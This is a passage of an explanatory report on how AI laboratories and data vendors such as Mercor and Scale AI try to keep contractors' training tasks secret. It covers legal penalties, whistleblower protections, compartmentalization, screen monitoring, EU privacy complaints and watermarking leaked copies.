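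Prosecutors can charge a person who has no assets. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, or fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and a worker who pasted a prompt into a chatbot to meet a deadline is an unlikely target.

The usual punishment is loss of work. Mercor's listed sanctions are pay reductions, removal from projects and suspension from the platform, with no mention of lawsuits. For the corporate lawyer with four weeks left on her project, removal would cost $6,800 to $9,600. If she thought Mercor had a 5% chance of catching her passing on a folder, her expected loss would be only $340 to $480. On her last day, she would risk only unpaid wages and future projects. Many people would still refuse to sell the folder, because they are honest or afraid of something worse than dismissal,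 but the financial penalty alone wouldn't deter someone offered several thousand dollars.

### What contractors may lawfully report

Some disclosures are legal whatever the agreement says. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), people may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a court filing made under seal. Companies must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with workers, including contractors and consultants. If they don't, they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from a worker they failed to tell.

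One lawsuit against Mercor alleges that a man accepted a project and then learned he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. If he believed this broke labour law, he could show the scripts to a lawyer or a state official without liability under trade secret law. He wouldn't have the same immunity if he gave them to a journalist. That law also doesn't expressly bar a claim against him for breach of contract, though a court might refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime.

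Protection from retaliation is less consistent. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a contractor who writes medical rubrics. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss pay and working conditions with each other, but it excludes independent contractors. If the misclassification suits succeeded, vendors might have to narrow some of their rules on what workers can say to colleagues. Anyone may report a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a company may not use an NDA to stop them.

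European rules cover more of these workers. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects self-employed people and those who work for a company's suppliers when they report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. A contractor in France may therefore have more protection than one in California for reporting the same project.

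Reporting illegal working conditions gives rivals little access to training secrets. Officials and lawyers receive the information in confidence, and the report seldom needs to include the scoring criteria.

### The agreements contractors signed with earlier employers

Many contractors already had confidentiality duties before they joined a vendor. A banker who builds financial models for an AI laboratory, for example, has usually promised the bank to keep its documents private. How contractors treat those earlier promises is some evidence of how they might treat a promise to the laboratory.

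WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real work from past jobs, with the confidential parts removed. The contractors had to decide which parts were confidential, without their former employers knowing, and those employers might have considered entire documents confidential. Under American law, a company that receives a secret can be liable if it had reason to know that the sender was breaking a duty to keep it. The instruction to remove confidential parts helps OpenAI's defence, but it also shows that OpenAI saw the risk that contractors would upload secrets.

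Vendors have made similar requests with stricter conditions. One listing in *Mercor Talent Marketplace* (2026) was for real investment memos, credit memos, audit reports and company board updates. The files had to be in Word, preferably with charts and detailed methods, and the sample paid one dollar. Applicants could submit only documents they had created themselves and had the right to share, and none that a current or former employer owned. Those conditions exclude most such documents, since a memo an analyst writes at work normally belongs to the firm. A self-employed consultant might own a few. Other applicants had to give up the chance of a larger licensing deal or convince themselves that they owned an old memo.

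In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Foody explains that companies such as Goldman Sachs may not want to supply data for automating their own business. Laboratories therefore hire contractors who used to work there and know how the work is done. This is lawful if the contractors bring only their skills. In November 2025, Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarized a Bloomberg report in which Foody acknowledged that trade secrets could be compromised, given the volume of work people submit. Some contractors still had their regular jobs, so they could open an employer's current files.

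These requests suggest that employers' NDAs leave people a good deal of freedom in practice. If contractors had refused to share anything resembling their old work, laboratories would have had little reason to keep asking for it. Those who accept are also making a judgement that few former employers will ever check. The requests don't prove that NDAs fail often, because nobody has published a count of how many uploaded documents contained confidential material.

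A laboratory relies on the same judgement when its contractors move to a competitor. It has one advantage over the bank, which is that its vendor can record what contractors open during the project. But a banker with a long career may stay loyal to a former employer or want a reference from it, whereas Katya never learned the name of the laboratory whose secrets she had promised to keep.

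## How work is divided, and what crosses the divisions

Katya's managers referred to the laboratory only as "the client", so she couldn't have told a rival whose model she was testing. This is a form of compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that each person sees only the part needed for the job. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, it protects a secret even from careless or dishonest people, since they can't disclose what they never saw. But contractors move between projects and vendors work for several laboratories at once, so what people learn on one project can reach another, however carefully each is divided.

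### Codenames and unnamed clients

Codenames and unnamed clients are standard practice in the industry, according to Dzieza. They hide which company a contractor's knowledge is about. A list of tax questions that an unidentified model gets wrong has limited use. If a laboratory knows that the model is its main competitor's next release, it can prepare to advertise its own results in tax. Hiding the client also makes poaching harder, because a recruiter can't search LinkedIn for people who have worked on one laboratory's projects if their profiles mention only "a top AI lab".

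Contractors on Scale AI projects told Business Insider that the client was often easy to guess. Sometimes the material is enough to suggest it, since anyone who tags Instagram videos all day will probably suspect Meta. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), about journalists on Scale's Outlier platform, names two of the labs in its headline. The Reuters Institute version quotes a reporter who had worked for Meta.

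Some workers don't know what their work is for. Tech Policy Press cites an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret US military unit through the vendor Appen. Telus, another vendor, offered Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage for a project called Spoofy Doo, whose client is still unknown.

The purpose of a training task is harder to hide from the person doing it. In Dzieza's feature, a former online tutor named Ernest marked to the millisecond when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. In many clips someone said "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, so he assumed he was helping a model to hold a natural conversation. If he was right, he had worked out what the laboratory was trying to improve, but not which laboratory it was or how well its model performed.

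### Separate teams, chats and platforms

Dividing a project into stages hides from the people working on it how the parts fit together. World-builders, for example, don't learn which questions the model gets wrong. Vendors would probably divide much of the work this way even if secrecy didn't matter, because a person who can invent a convincing mining budget isn't necessarily good at writing rubrics.

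The stages aren't always separate. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a worker with a PhD who said that people with and without advanced degrees all did the same tasks. Another worker, on Google projects for the vendor GlobalLogic, used to judge a model's answers for accuracy and tone but now gets completely different tasks every day, so she sees more of what Google wants from its models.

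A separate chat workspace keeps people on one project from reading the instructions and questions of another, but it hides much less from people on the same project. On Mercor's Instagram project, thousands shared one workspace. On the successor project, Nova, Mercor blocked direct messages, which makes it harder to compare notes in private, although Mercor may have done this to contain complaints. Workers were soon in contact anyway, when one worker's email to the support desk somehow went to more than a thousand people on the project, who began replying to all.

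A laboratory that wants more protection can pay a vendor for a team that works for no other customer. Members of that team can't apply what they learn to a competitor's project at the same vendor, at least until their own project ends.

A laboratory can also keep the work in-house, as OpenAI and xAI partly do, so that no vendor sees what it is building. Google has a further advantage because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, as Kourabi and Patel point out. It doesn't have to ask an outside firm for copies, which would reveal which of these applications its models are learning to use. By contrast, each firm that sells OpenAI copies of websites knows at least which sites it copied. Employees who do the work in-house can still talk about it or leave for a competitor.

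### How much a few people can piece together

The headcount formula gave the chance that anybody on a project discloses something. A related formula estimates how much of the project a rival could reconstruct by talking to several people. Suppose each person sees a random share *f* of it. The chance that one person has missed a given part is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *k* people have all missed it is (1 − *f*)^*k*. Together they have therefore seen, on average,

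1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

of the project. If each person sees 10%, ten people together have seen about 65% and twenty-two have seen about 90%. Ten people don't cover everything because their shares overlap. If the vendor could reduce each share to 1%, a rival would need about 230 people to reach 90%.

Real projects are less secure than this in one respect, because everyone gets the same instructions and a rival can obtain them from a single contractor. That contractor may also know how the instructions changed. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and comparing the versions can show what the client found wrong with the earlier work.

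In another respect real projects are more secure, since some parts reach no contractor at all. These include the training algorithm, the proportions of different data and the results of training. Let *c* be the share that everyone sees and *h* the share that no contractor sees. If each person also sees a random share *f* of the rest, *k* people together have seen

*c* + (1 − *c* − *h*)(1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*).

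The table compares the two formulas for *f* = 10%. The last column uses invented shares, with 20% of the project visible to everyone and 30% visible to no one.

| People who talk | Simple formula | With shared and hidden parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | 34% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% |
| 22 | 90% | 65% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 70% |

The rival gets more than the simple formula predicts with up to four people and less with five or more, and it can never get more than 70%. The percentages measure quantity, not value. The instructions may be worth more than all the individual tasks, and the hidden part may be worth more than either.

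When a project is split into separate stages, how much the rival learns depends on which people talk. Suppose there are three stages of equal size, and each person sees 30% of one stage, or 10% of the whole project. Ten people from the rubric team would together have seen 97% of their stage but only 32% of the project. Four people from each stage would together have seen 76% of the project, slightly more than the 72% that the simple formula gives for twelve people.

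Dividing work into stages therefore protects well against a rival that happens to hire a few former colleagues, but poorly against one that chooses its hires carefully. Such a rival has to know who did what. Codenames and vague profiles make that harder to find out, though a leaked list of contractors would make it much easier.

The other difficulty is that some people's jobs let them see much of the project. A reviewer who has seen half of it knows about as much as seven writers combined who have each seen a random tenth. A vendor can give every writer a small share and still lose most of the benefit of dividing the work if every task passes through the same few reviewers.

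### Contractors who work for more than one laboratory

The screenwriter Ruth Fowler took 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months, an average of one every twelve days, according to *I Work in Hollywood* (2026). These included the seven projects in three months that she describes in the essay excerpted by Longreads. She could remember something from every vendor, however well each one divided its work.

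She may be unusual. Kourabi and Patel write that experts' contracts typically last at least three months, which would allow about four in a row each year, compared with her rate of thirty. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of 160 American data workers, the median time with the current employer was one year, though a worker can go through many projects in that time. The survey went out through social media and workers' networks, so the respondents aren't a random sample. Few of them were probably doing the expert work that laboratories now buy, since their median pay was $15 an hour.

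Published surveys give only indirect evidence of how many people work for several vendors. Among AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents, 37% had one other job and 18% had two or more, but those jobs could be outside data work. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, surveyed a more educated group, 84% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. It reports that 94% had other professional or academic activities, which could also be outside data work.

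Oxford Economics also adjusted its estimate of nearly 200,000 American earning opportunities to avoid counting people more than once if they contract on several platforms, which it calls multi-homing. The practice is evidently common enough to matter when counting this workforce. There is similar evidence from simpler online work. In a survey summarized by UCLA Anderson Review, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk named 20 other platforms between them. Most of these crowd workers did the work alongside something else.

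The number of competing laboratories a person has worked for matters more for secrecy than the number of vendors, but none of these surveys counts laboratories. Anthropic buys from several platforms, according to a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), so someone who changes vendor may still work for Anthropic. Mercor serves several competing laboratories, so its contractors can move from one to another without changing vendor.

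A rough calculation suggests that contractors who take many projects usually work for more than one laboratory. Dzieza reports that about half a dozen companies buy this data in bulk. If each of a contractor's seven projects were equally likely to come from any of six laboratories, the contractor would work for 4.3 laboratories on average. The projects probably cluster, because someone who has done well on one laboratory's rubrics is a natural choice for its next batch. But even if 60% of the available projects came from one laboratory, the chance that all seven came from it would be about 3%.

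Contracts restrict movement between companies less than one might expect, since a ban like OpenAI's on working for two laboratories at once ends with the assignment. Workers in Dzieza's feature sign up for Handshake, Micro1 or Alignerr while they wait for a Mercor project. They have little choice, because work is hard to get. Katya, one of the workers in the feature, applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

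Hiding the client also makes a ban on working for competitors hard to apply. A law firm can check a new case against its client list and decline it if there is a conflict, but a contractor who doesn't know who her clients are can't. If she has guessed who they are, her agreement with the first vendor forbids her to tell the second. The two vendors could compare records, but each would have to reveal its contractors and customers to the other. Only a vendor that serves both laboratories can easily see the conflict, and it may have good reason to put an experienced contractor on the second project anyway.

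Anonymity reduces the harm when someone moves to a rival's project. If Katya did, she might mention that a model she once tested was bad at a certain kind of marketing copy. Her new client wouldn't know whether she meant a competitor's next release or its own old model. But it could use her advice on writing rubrics without knowing where she had learned it.

### Vendors that work for competing laboratories

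A vendor's own staff, software and methods would connect its customers even if no contractor ever changed vendor. Mercor tries to keep its important customers apart. At the Sequoia Capital event, Foody said that for custom data it has teams that are "siloed and fully exclusive to critical customers", and that those customers own the resulting datasets.

If Mercor keeps this promise, the team that writes one customer's rubrics won't carry them to another. But the promise covers only critical customers, and Foody didn't define that term or say how long a team stays exclusive. Few experts would wait unpaid for the same laboratory's next order, so some presumably join other teams when a project ends.

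Foody also said that exclusive customers benefit from all the infrastructure Mercor has built. That infrastructure is shared, so when Mercor learns to build a better copy of an office application or verify scores faster, it has no obvious reason to use the improvement for only one laboratory. The separation therefore protects tasks better than it protects the knowledge of how to make them.

Foody openly told a room of company founders that the technology Mercor had developed with the laboratories was now spreading to businesses that build products on AI models. He said Mercor's customers include Harvey, which makes legal software, and Cognition, which makes a programming agent. Cognition's agent competes with the laboratories' own programming tools. The laboratories may have agreed to this, and some of the technology was Mercor's to begin with. But a laboratory that helps a vendor improve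 its methods should expect other customers to benefit eventually.

Environment firms can pass on methods in the same way. Most of them sell to laboratories under exclusive contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. They also believe that Anthropic requires its suppliers to use particular sandbox frameworks, the software that isolates a running model from other systems. A firm that sells an environment exclusively to Anthropic can't sell it to Google, but its engineers still know what Anthropic's framework required and which mistakes they made while adapting to it. That knowledge will probably improve the next environment they build, whoever buys it.

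Longer chains of suppliers create more points where information passes from one company to another. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that GlobalLogic directly employs some of the workers on its Google projects and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Those firms may never see a task, but they know how many workers of each kind GlobalLogic wants, and they may also supply other vendors.

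Mercor says openly that buyers of its ready-made datasets don't get exclusive use of them. Foody said newer laboratories tend to choose these datasets because it would make little sense for ten laboratories to each build the same thing.

A contractor who describes a task from such a dataset gives away little, since any competitor can buy the original. The vendor's choice of subject could still reveal what laboratories have ordered privately. If three laboratories have ordered insurance tasks, the vendor might build a general insurance dataset for everyone else. The dataset need not contain anything from the three private projects, but the vendor would have learned from those orders that it was worth making.

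Laboratories accept some shared vendors. They used Scale AI while it worked for their competitors, and its revenue exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024. Several mostly stopped using it after Meta bought 49% of the company. Kourabi and Patel say these laboratories wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they needed most. Some of Scale's staff also moved to Meta's superintelligence group, mostly into leadership. The news about Scale's open documents appeared at about the same time, so the purchase may not explain every laboratory's departure.

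Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale changed Scale's incentives. An independent vendor that passes one customer's plans to another risks losing both. After the purchase, leaks to Meta could benefit Scale's largest shareholder. Even if Scale had kept every team separate, it could have had trouble persuading a competitor of Meta's to stay. Mercor has no such owner, which may reassure its customers more than the promise of exclusive teams does.

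### When a shared supplier is worth the leakage

Economists have studied the same choice in other industries, usually with models of retailers that buy from a common manufacturer. Li (2002), in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition*, considers retailers who each know something about demand that the manufacturer doesn't. If one of them tells the manufacturer that demand is strong, the manufacturer can raise its wholesale price, which Li calls the direct effect. The other retailers can infer from the manufacturer's behaviour what the first one said and order more themselves, which is the leakage effect. Both effects hurt the retailer that shared the information, so it prefers not to share.

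An order for training tasks can have both effects. If a laboratory tells a vendor that it urgently needs 500 chemists, the vendor can charge more. Other laboratories can then learn from the advertisements for chemists that someone is working on chemistry.

Li's result is different for information about a firm's own costs. A retailer with unusually low costs may want its competitors to find out, because they will then expect it to sell a lot and will order less themselves. Leakage alone would therefore encourage the retailer to share, but the direct effect still discourages sharing. Li also describes conditions under which the manufacturer can pay for the information and both sides are better off. By analogy, a laboratory might explain its scoring methods to a vendor in return for a lower price or first choice of experts.

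*Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* (Anand and Goyal, 2009) studies how a buyer can adapt when its supplier may reveal its orders. An established firm knows whether demand will be high or low, but a new competitor doesn't. Their shared supplier can show the competitor what the established firm ordered. The established firm may then order the same quantity in both cases so that its order reveals nothing, but it gives up some profit because the quantity is wrong in at least one of them. It can even be better off not learning about demand at all.

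A laboratory could do the same by ordering steady numbers of tasks in many fields, including some it doesn't need. It could also split an order among vendors so that none sees the total. Anthropic's use of many environment firms has that effect, even if its aim is lower prices. The drawback is that more firms hold a piece of the order.

Both models concern information about demand or costs, which soon goes out of date. A rival may also learn one of a laboratory's methods, which it can keep using for years. In either case, a shared vendor is worth using if *A* + *G* > *L*, where *A* is what the laboratory gains from better or cheaper tasks, *G* is the value of what the vendor has learned from other customers, and *L* is the expected loss from what those customers learn in return.

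Laboratories could reasonably share Scale for years and then leave within weeks, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a shared vendor saves a laboratory $30 million a year compared with doing the work itself, and methods from other customers are worth another $10 million. If there is a 20% chance that the laboratory's own methods reach a rival and cost it $150 million, the expected loss is $30 million. That is less than the $40 million gain, so the laboratory should stay. If a competitor then buys half the vendor and the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss becomes $75 million, and the laboratory should leave even though the tasks are as good as before.

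*G* depends on the laboratory's position. A laboratory that is behind has fewer methods to lose and more to learn from a vendor that has worked for the leaders. A leader mostly teaches the vendor things that help other laboratories catch up. This would explain why Foody's critical customers pay for exclusive teams while newer laboratories buy ready-made data.

Exclusivity is expensive because a vendor can sell the same data many times. If ten laboratories would each pay $1.5 million for a dataset, the vendor expects $15 million. A laboratory that wants the dataset to itself has to match that, so it pays an extra $13.5 million to keep the data from the other nine. That would usually be a waste of money for a ready-made collection of accounting problems, but it might be worthwhile for tasks based on a weakness the laboratory has only just found in its own model.

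### Workers without context write worse tasks

Compartmentalization can make the tasks worse. A lawyer who knows that the model overlooks dates in long email threads can write twenty good questions about that weakness. If she is told only to write difficult questions about contracts, she has to find the weakness by trial and error and may spend days on problems the laboratory doesn't care about.

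Foody gave the example of a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour, or $1,500. Suppose, using made-up rates, that the client accepts 60% of tasks from writers who know what it is looking for and 40% from writers who don't. If the vendor pays for rejected work too, an accepted task costs $2,500 in the first case and $3,750 in the second, so keeping the writers uninformed adds $1.25 million to the cost of 1,000 accepted tasks. Telling them about the weakness would be worthwhile unless the laboratory expected to lose more than that from the additional leaks. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares informed and uninformed task writers.

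Workers complain about a lack of guidance. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. The fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy, but her written guidance didn't cover the range of answers she had to rate. Chris, the television producer in Dzieza's feature, asked for guidance and got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment".

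Secrecy probably accounts for only part of this. Vendors are in a hurry, and training costs money. A rater for the vendor WeLocalize said that employers merely suggest training so that they don't have to pay for it. The senior data-company employee who complained that laboratories keep vendors uninformed said that vendors then inevitably do the same to contributors, but was talking mainly about when work would start and stop. A vendor could give its contractors much better instructions without telling them anything more about the client.

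The measures also differ in how much they damage the work. Hiding the laboratory's name does little harm, because a contractor rarely needs it to write a good rubric. Hiding what the model gets wrong does more harm, because the task is supposed to correct those errors. Restricting chat also causes problems. On Nova, with the help room gone, thousands of people asked the same basic questions at once, including whether they had to repeat assessments they had already passed. Restrictions can also drive these questions to outside forums.

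One compromise is to give the full context to a few reviewers and let them correct everyone else's work. The writers then know less, but they waste time on tasks a better-informed person would never have started, and each reviewer knows as much as several writers. A laboratory that worries about how much the reviewers know can employ them directly and leave the vendor to manage the writers.

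## Access controls, monitoring and tracing

Somebody has to read each task to write or check it, however finely a vendor divides a project. Vendors therefore try to control who reads each task and what that person can do with the text on screen. They can also mark their documents so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. Most of these controls depend on a computer that the contractor owns, and none of them affects what the contractor remembers.

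### Checking who gets in

Before Katya, the former content marketer, could start at Mercor, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software, Dzieza reports. A background check can turn up a false name, an invented degree or a fraud conviction, which makes it harder for a rival to sign somebody up under a false identity. It can't show whether an honest lawyer will be furious about a pay cut in six months or describe a rubric in her next job interview.

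Scale AI relies more on identity checks. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025) for contributors, background checks are opt-in, but the company may examine identity documents and faces when someone joins Outlier and "at regular intervals thereafter". It may also give clients contributors' names, locations and qualifications, partly to show that it has confirmed who they are. A laboratory that asks for those names can keep its own list of everyone who has read its tasks, which would be useful if the vendor lost its records or a competitor bought the vendor.

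An identity check at sign-up shows who opened an account but doesn't show who is using it now. One account broker told AlgorithmWatch that he prepared ten false Outlier accounts a day for work. The reporters posed as someone willing to lend an identity but stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they didn't test his claim.

Repeated face checks are meant to catch people who have bought or rented an account. One worker told researchers that she had been asked to verify her identity seven or eight times in two years, mostly by scanning her face from the front and both sides, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. At eight checks in two years, somebody who rents an account for two weeks has only about a 15% chance of facing one. A cooperating owner can also take the check herself. More frequent checks would catch more renters, but honest workers would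 have to take them too.

### Limiting what a contractor can copy

With named access, a document opens only for accounts on a list, so a forwarded link like those to Scale's manuals doesn't work for outsiders. The vendor can also see who opened what. People on the list can still read the manual and tell others about it. The list also has to be kept current, and if all 5,000 people on a project are replaced within a year, a manager has to add about 100 names and remove about 100 each week.

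Many contractors work in a browser tool hosted by the vendor or the laboratory, such as OpenAI's Feather. If the tool shows one task at a time, there is no folder to download, and copying 200 rubrics takes 200 page views, which the server can count and limit. With a cap of 30 tasks a day, copying them would take a week. But reviewers legitimately open far more tasks than writers do, so a limit high enough for them would hardly restrain anyone else.

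A remote desktop is stricter. The contractor's computer only displays the screen of a machine in a data centre, so the files never reach her disk, and an administrator can switch off copy and paste between the two machines. Switching it off would have stopped the retail expert from pasting her prompt into ChatGPT, though she could have retyped it. A ten-kilobyte prompt and rubric is about 1,700 words, or roughly half an hour of typing, so nobody would copy a whole project that way. Photographing the screen with a phone is much quicker, and no setting on the remote machine can prevent it.

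The vendor could issue its own laptops, which would give it control of everything on the machine except the view of the screen. This is expensive for short contracts. An $800 laptop adds about $13 an hour for someone who works 60 hours, unless the vendor gets it back in good condition. Company equipment would also strengthen the case that the workers are employees.

### Recording the screen

Mercor used monitoring software called Insightful on the projects that Dzieza describes. It tracked Chris, the former television producer, to the second and, if he stopped typing for a few minutes, asked whether he had been working. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Data companies told Dzieza that they need such software to count hours and catch people using AI. Neither purpose is to protect secrets, although the same records could show that a contractor had pasted a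 task somewhere else.

Outlier has used a similar program, Hubstaff. Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026) reports that Hubstaff takes screenshots of workers' browsers to check which sites they visit. A source at Scale told The Guardian that the company used it to pay people accurately, not to "actively monitor" them. If the company doesn't review the screenshots, they deter only workers who think it might.

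In August 2026 Outlier published separate terms for screen monitoring. On certain projects, Outlier captures the contractor's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026). Scale warns that the images may include private messages and other open applications. Monitoring runs only during work sessions, while the contractor is sharing her screen.

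The chance of recording a contractor's chatbot use depends heavily on how often the software takes a picture. Suppose a contractor spends 20 seconds pasting a prompt into a chatbot, at a moment unrelated to the timing of the captures. With one capture a minute, the chance that the chatbot appears in a picture is one in three. If she does it ten times, the chance of at least one picture is about 98%. With six captures an hour, which would fit Mercor's description of several, the chance is about 3% if she does it once and 29% if she does it ten times. Neither program records anything she does on her phone.

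If 5,000 people each work six hours a week, one screen capture a minute produces 1.8 million images a week, so software must sort them before a person can find the relevant one. Large employers already buy programs for this kind of search. Christl, a researcher at the Austrian institute Cracked Labs, describes how Microsoft's Purview profiles employees' behaviour, ranks employees by risk and can record their screens as "forensic evidence".

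Rare offences are hard to find this way even with good software. Suppose five of the 5,000 are copying tasks, and the program flags 80% of copiers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag four copiers and about 50 innocent people. A vendor that dismissed all 54 would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, and would give 50 people a grievance. Recordings are more useful once the vendor suspects someone, because it can then review that person's sessions. Even then, a gap in the recording proves little. Chris switched Insightful off to work unpaid, and his record would look much like that of someone who switched it off to copy tasks.

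Screen recordings also create copies of the material they are supposed to protect, which is why plaintiffs' claims about screenshots in the Mercor breach matter to the laboratories. Insightful, the software company, says on its *Screen Monitoring* page that customers can turn off capture for a particular application, team or person, and that it blurs images by default. Mercor could therefore exclude a client's platform and keep no images of its rubrics. But then the recordings wouldn't show what a contractor did there, and a blurred image is poor evidence of what she copied. Mercor hasn't published which settings it uses.

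Screen recording also misses what workers say in conversation. A Spanish mathematician who works for Outlier withheld his name from La Nación because his terms forbid disclosing confidential information. He then explained that he writes a prompt to which the model gives two answers, at least one of which must contain an error, and listed the criteria he uses to grade them. This information would not help a rival much, but he could have told a competitor more in the same way.

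### How much monitoring European law allows

La Nación's interview accompanied a study of Outlier that two groups published in October 2026. DiPLab, based in Paris, studies the human work behind AI, and Reversing.Works takes apart the software of online work platforms to see what it collects. The researchers spoke to 35 European workers in 12 countries, who shared their computers' network traffic. They found that a tool called FullStory recorded every click and every time the mouse passed over part of a page, which let them reconstruct a session in almost as much detail as a screen recording. Simone Robutti of Reversing.Works said that Outlier can't use the tool to follow people to other websites. FullStory could in theory connect a person's activity across its customers' sites, but he had no evidence that it did.

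On 27 October the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to AFP. The Straits Times reported that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and face checks that Outlier repeats without explanation. The group also alleges that four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no reply.

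Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said it discloses its practices, requires workers' consent for them, and uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people correctly. A spokesperson said contributors on some projects also opt into a separate tool, which they switch on themselves, that records their time and screen activity. Regulators haven't decided whether Scale broke the law.

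The legal dispute is largely about necessity and proportion. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may process personal data for a legitimate interest, such as protecting a client's secrets, only if it needs the data for that purpose and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the interest. If a less intrusive method would work as well, the company has to use it. According to Centrum.cz, Scale relies on legitimate interest, not consent, for its screen monitoring. Scale can still ask workers to switch the tool on, because the click that starts a recording doesn't have to be its legal basis. Consent would be a weak basis anyway because it has to be freely given. According to La Nación, many workers in the study got 70% to 100% of their income from Outlier, so they could hardly refuse.

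The result of the test depends on the tool. The trade in accounts is a good reason for some face checks. However, EU law requires a further ground, such as explicit consent, before a company uses biometric data to identify someone. Scale AI lists only its legitimate interest for identity verification, though it may ask for explicit consent during the check. A capture once a minute, limited to sensitive projects and working time, is easier to justify than the same capture on every project. Protecting a rubric does not seem to require recording every mouse movement.

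The trackers from Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn are even harder to justify as security. noyb says these platforms received workers' IP addresses and contact details. Meta and Microsoft, which own Facebook and LinkedIn, train their own models, and a list of people who work on Outlier would help anyone who wanted to recruit or question them. There is no evidence that either company has used the data this way, but sending it to them can't make the projects more secret. Some monitoring products collect even more. Researchers at Northeastern University found that three of nine workplace apps could record a worker's location at any time, even when running in the background.

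A regulator could also ask whether Scale might prevent leaks without collecting any data. Thomas Le Bonniec, who led the DiPLab study, said that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times. That allows about seven minutes a task, even for someone who works all 24 hours. Dropping the bonuses might make hurried workers less likely to use chatbots or share their accounts.

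### Ending access

A sudden lockout, like the one Fowler described, keeps a contractor from reading the next batch of tasks, but it closes only the accounts that the vendor controls. Some contractors also have a login for the client's Slack, and A.Team's engineers can change code in the customer's repository. That access remains until somebody tells the client. In SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises organizations to require outside providers to report when a person with credentials leaves or changes jobs. Speed matters on large projects because if about 100 people leave every week and the client takes three days to close their accounts, about 40 former contractors have access at any moment.

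### Tracing a leaked document

After a contractor leaves with a copy, a laboratory can still try to trace the copy to its source. The simplest method is a decoy, an invented record that nobody needs for their work. A vendor might put a file named "final rubrics" in a folder and get an alert whenever someone opens it. This catches people who look through other teams' files, but not those who copy the tasks they are working on.

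A laboratory can also plant a decoy inside a task. For example, it could add an invented court case to the background documents of a legal task, using a different case for each vendor. If a rival's model later cites one of these cases, the laboratory has a good idea which vendor's copy leaked. It must remove the invented cases before training its own model, or that model may learn to cite them too.

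A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks for language models, includes one in its files so that developers can filter the files out of their training data. A canary in confidential tasks would serve as a test for leaks, because a model that can complete the string from its first half has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. But a thief who knows about canaries can find and remove them with a simple search.

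To identify a person, the vendor has to give every reader a slightly different copy. One might read "for example" where another reads "for instance". Each place with two possible wordings doubles the number of versions, so fifteen such places give

2^15 = 32,768

versions, enough for each of the roughly 30,000 people who work for Mercor in a typical week. If a complete copy turns up on a public website, Mercor could compare the fifteen places with its records and find the reader whose copy it was.

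Fifteen places are enough to give each reader a different version, but about 92% of the possible versions would then belong to somebody. If the leaker accidentally changes one of those places, the altered text will usually match an innocent colleague's version. With more places, most versions belong to nobody, so the vendor can tell that the text has been altered.

| Places that vary | Possible versions | Share in use by 30,000 readers | Innocent readers who still match if only half the places survive |
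|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 92% | about 234 (seven places left) |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9% | about 29 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.003% | about 1 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 0.000003% | almost none |

The last column matters when two contractors compare their copies. The copies will differ in about half the places, and the pair can mix the two wordings there as they like. They won't notice the places where their copies agree, so the wording in those places will stay in the leaked version. With forty places, about twenty would stay unchanged, which would probably still be enough to identify the pair.

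Ten contractors who pool their copies are much harder to trace. The chance that all ten copies match at any one place is about 0.2%, so the contractors can find nearly every variation by comparing them. The mathematician Gábor Tardos showed in 2003 that a reliable code is still possible, but the number of places it needs grows with the square of the number of people pooling copies. Protection against ten takes about 25 times as many places as protection against two, and a ten-page manual may not have that many harmless choices of wording.

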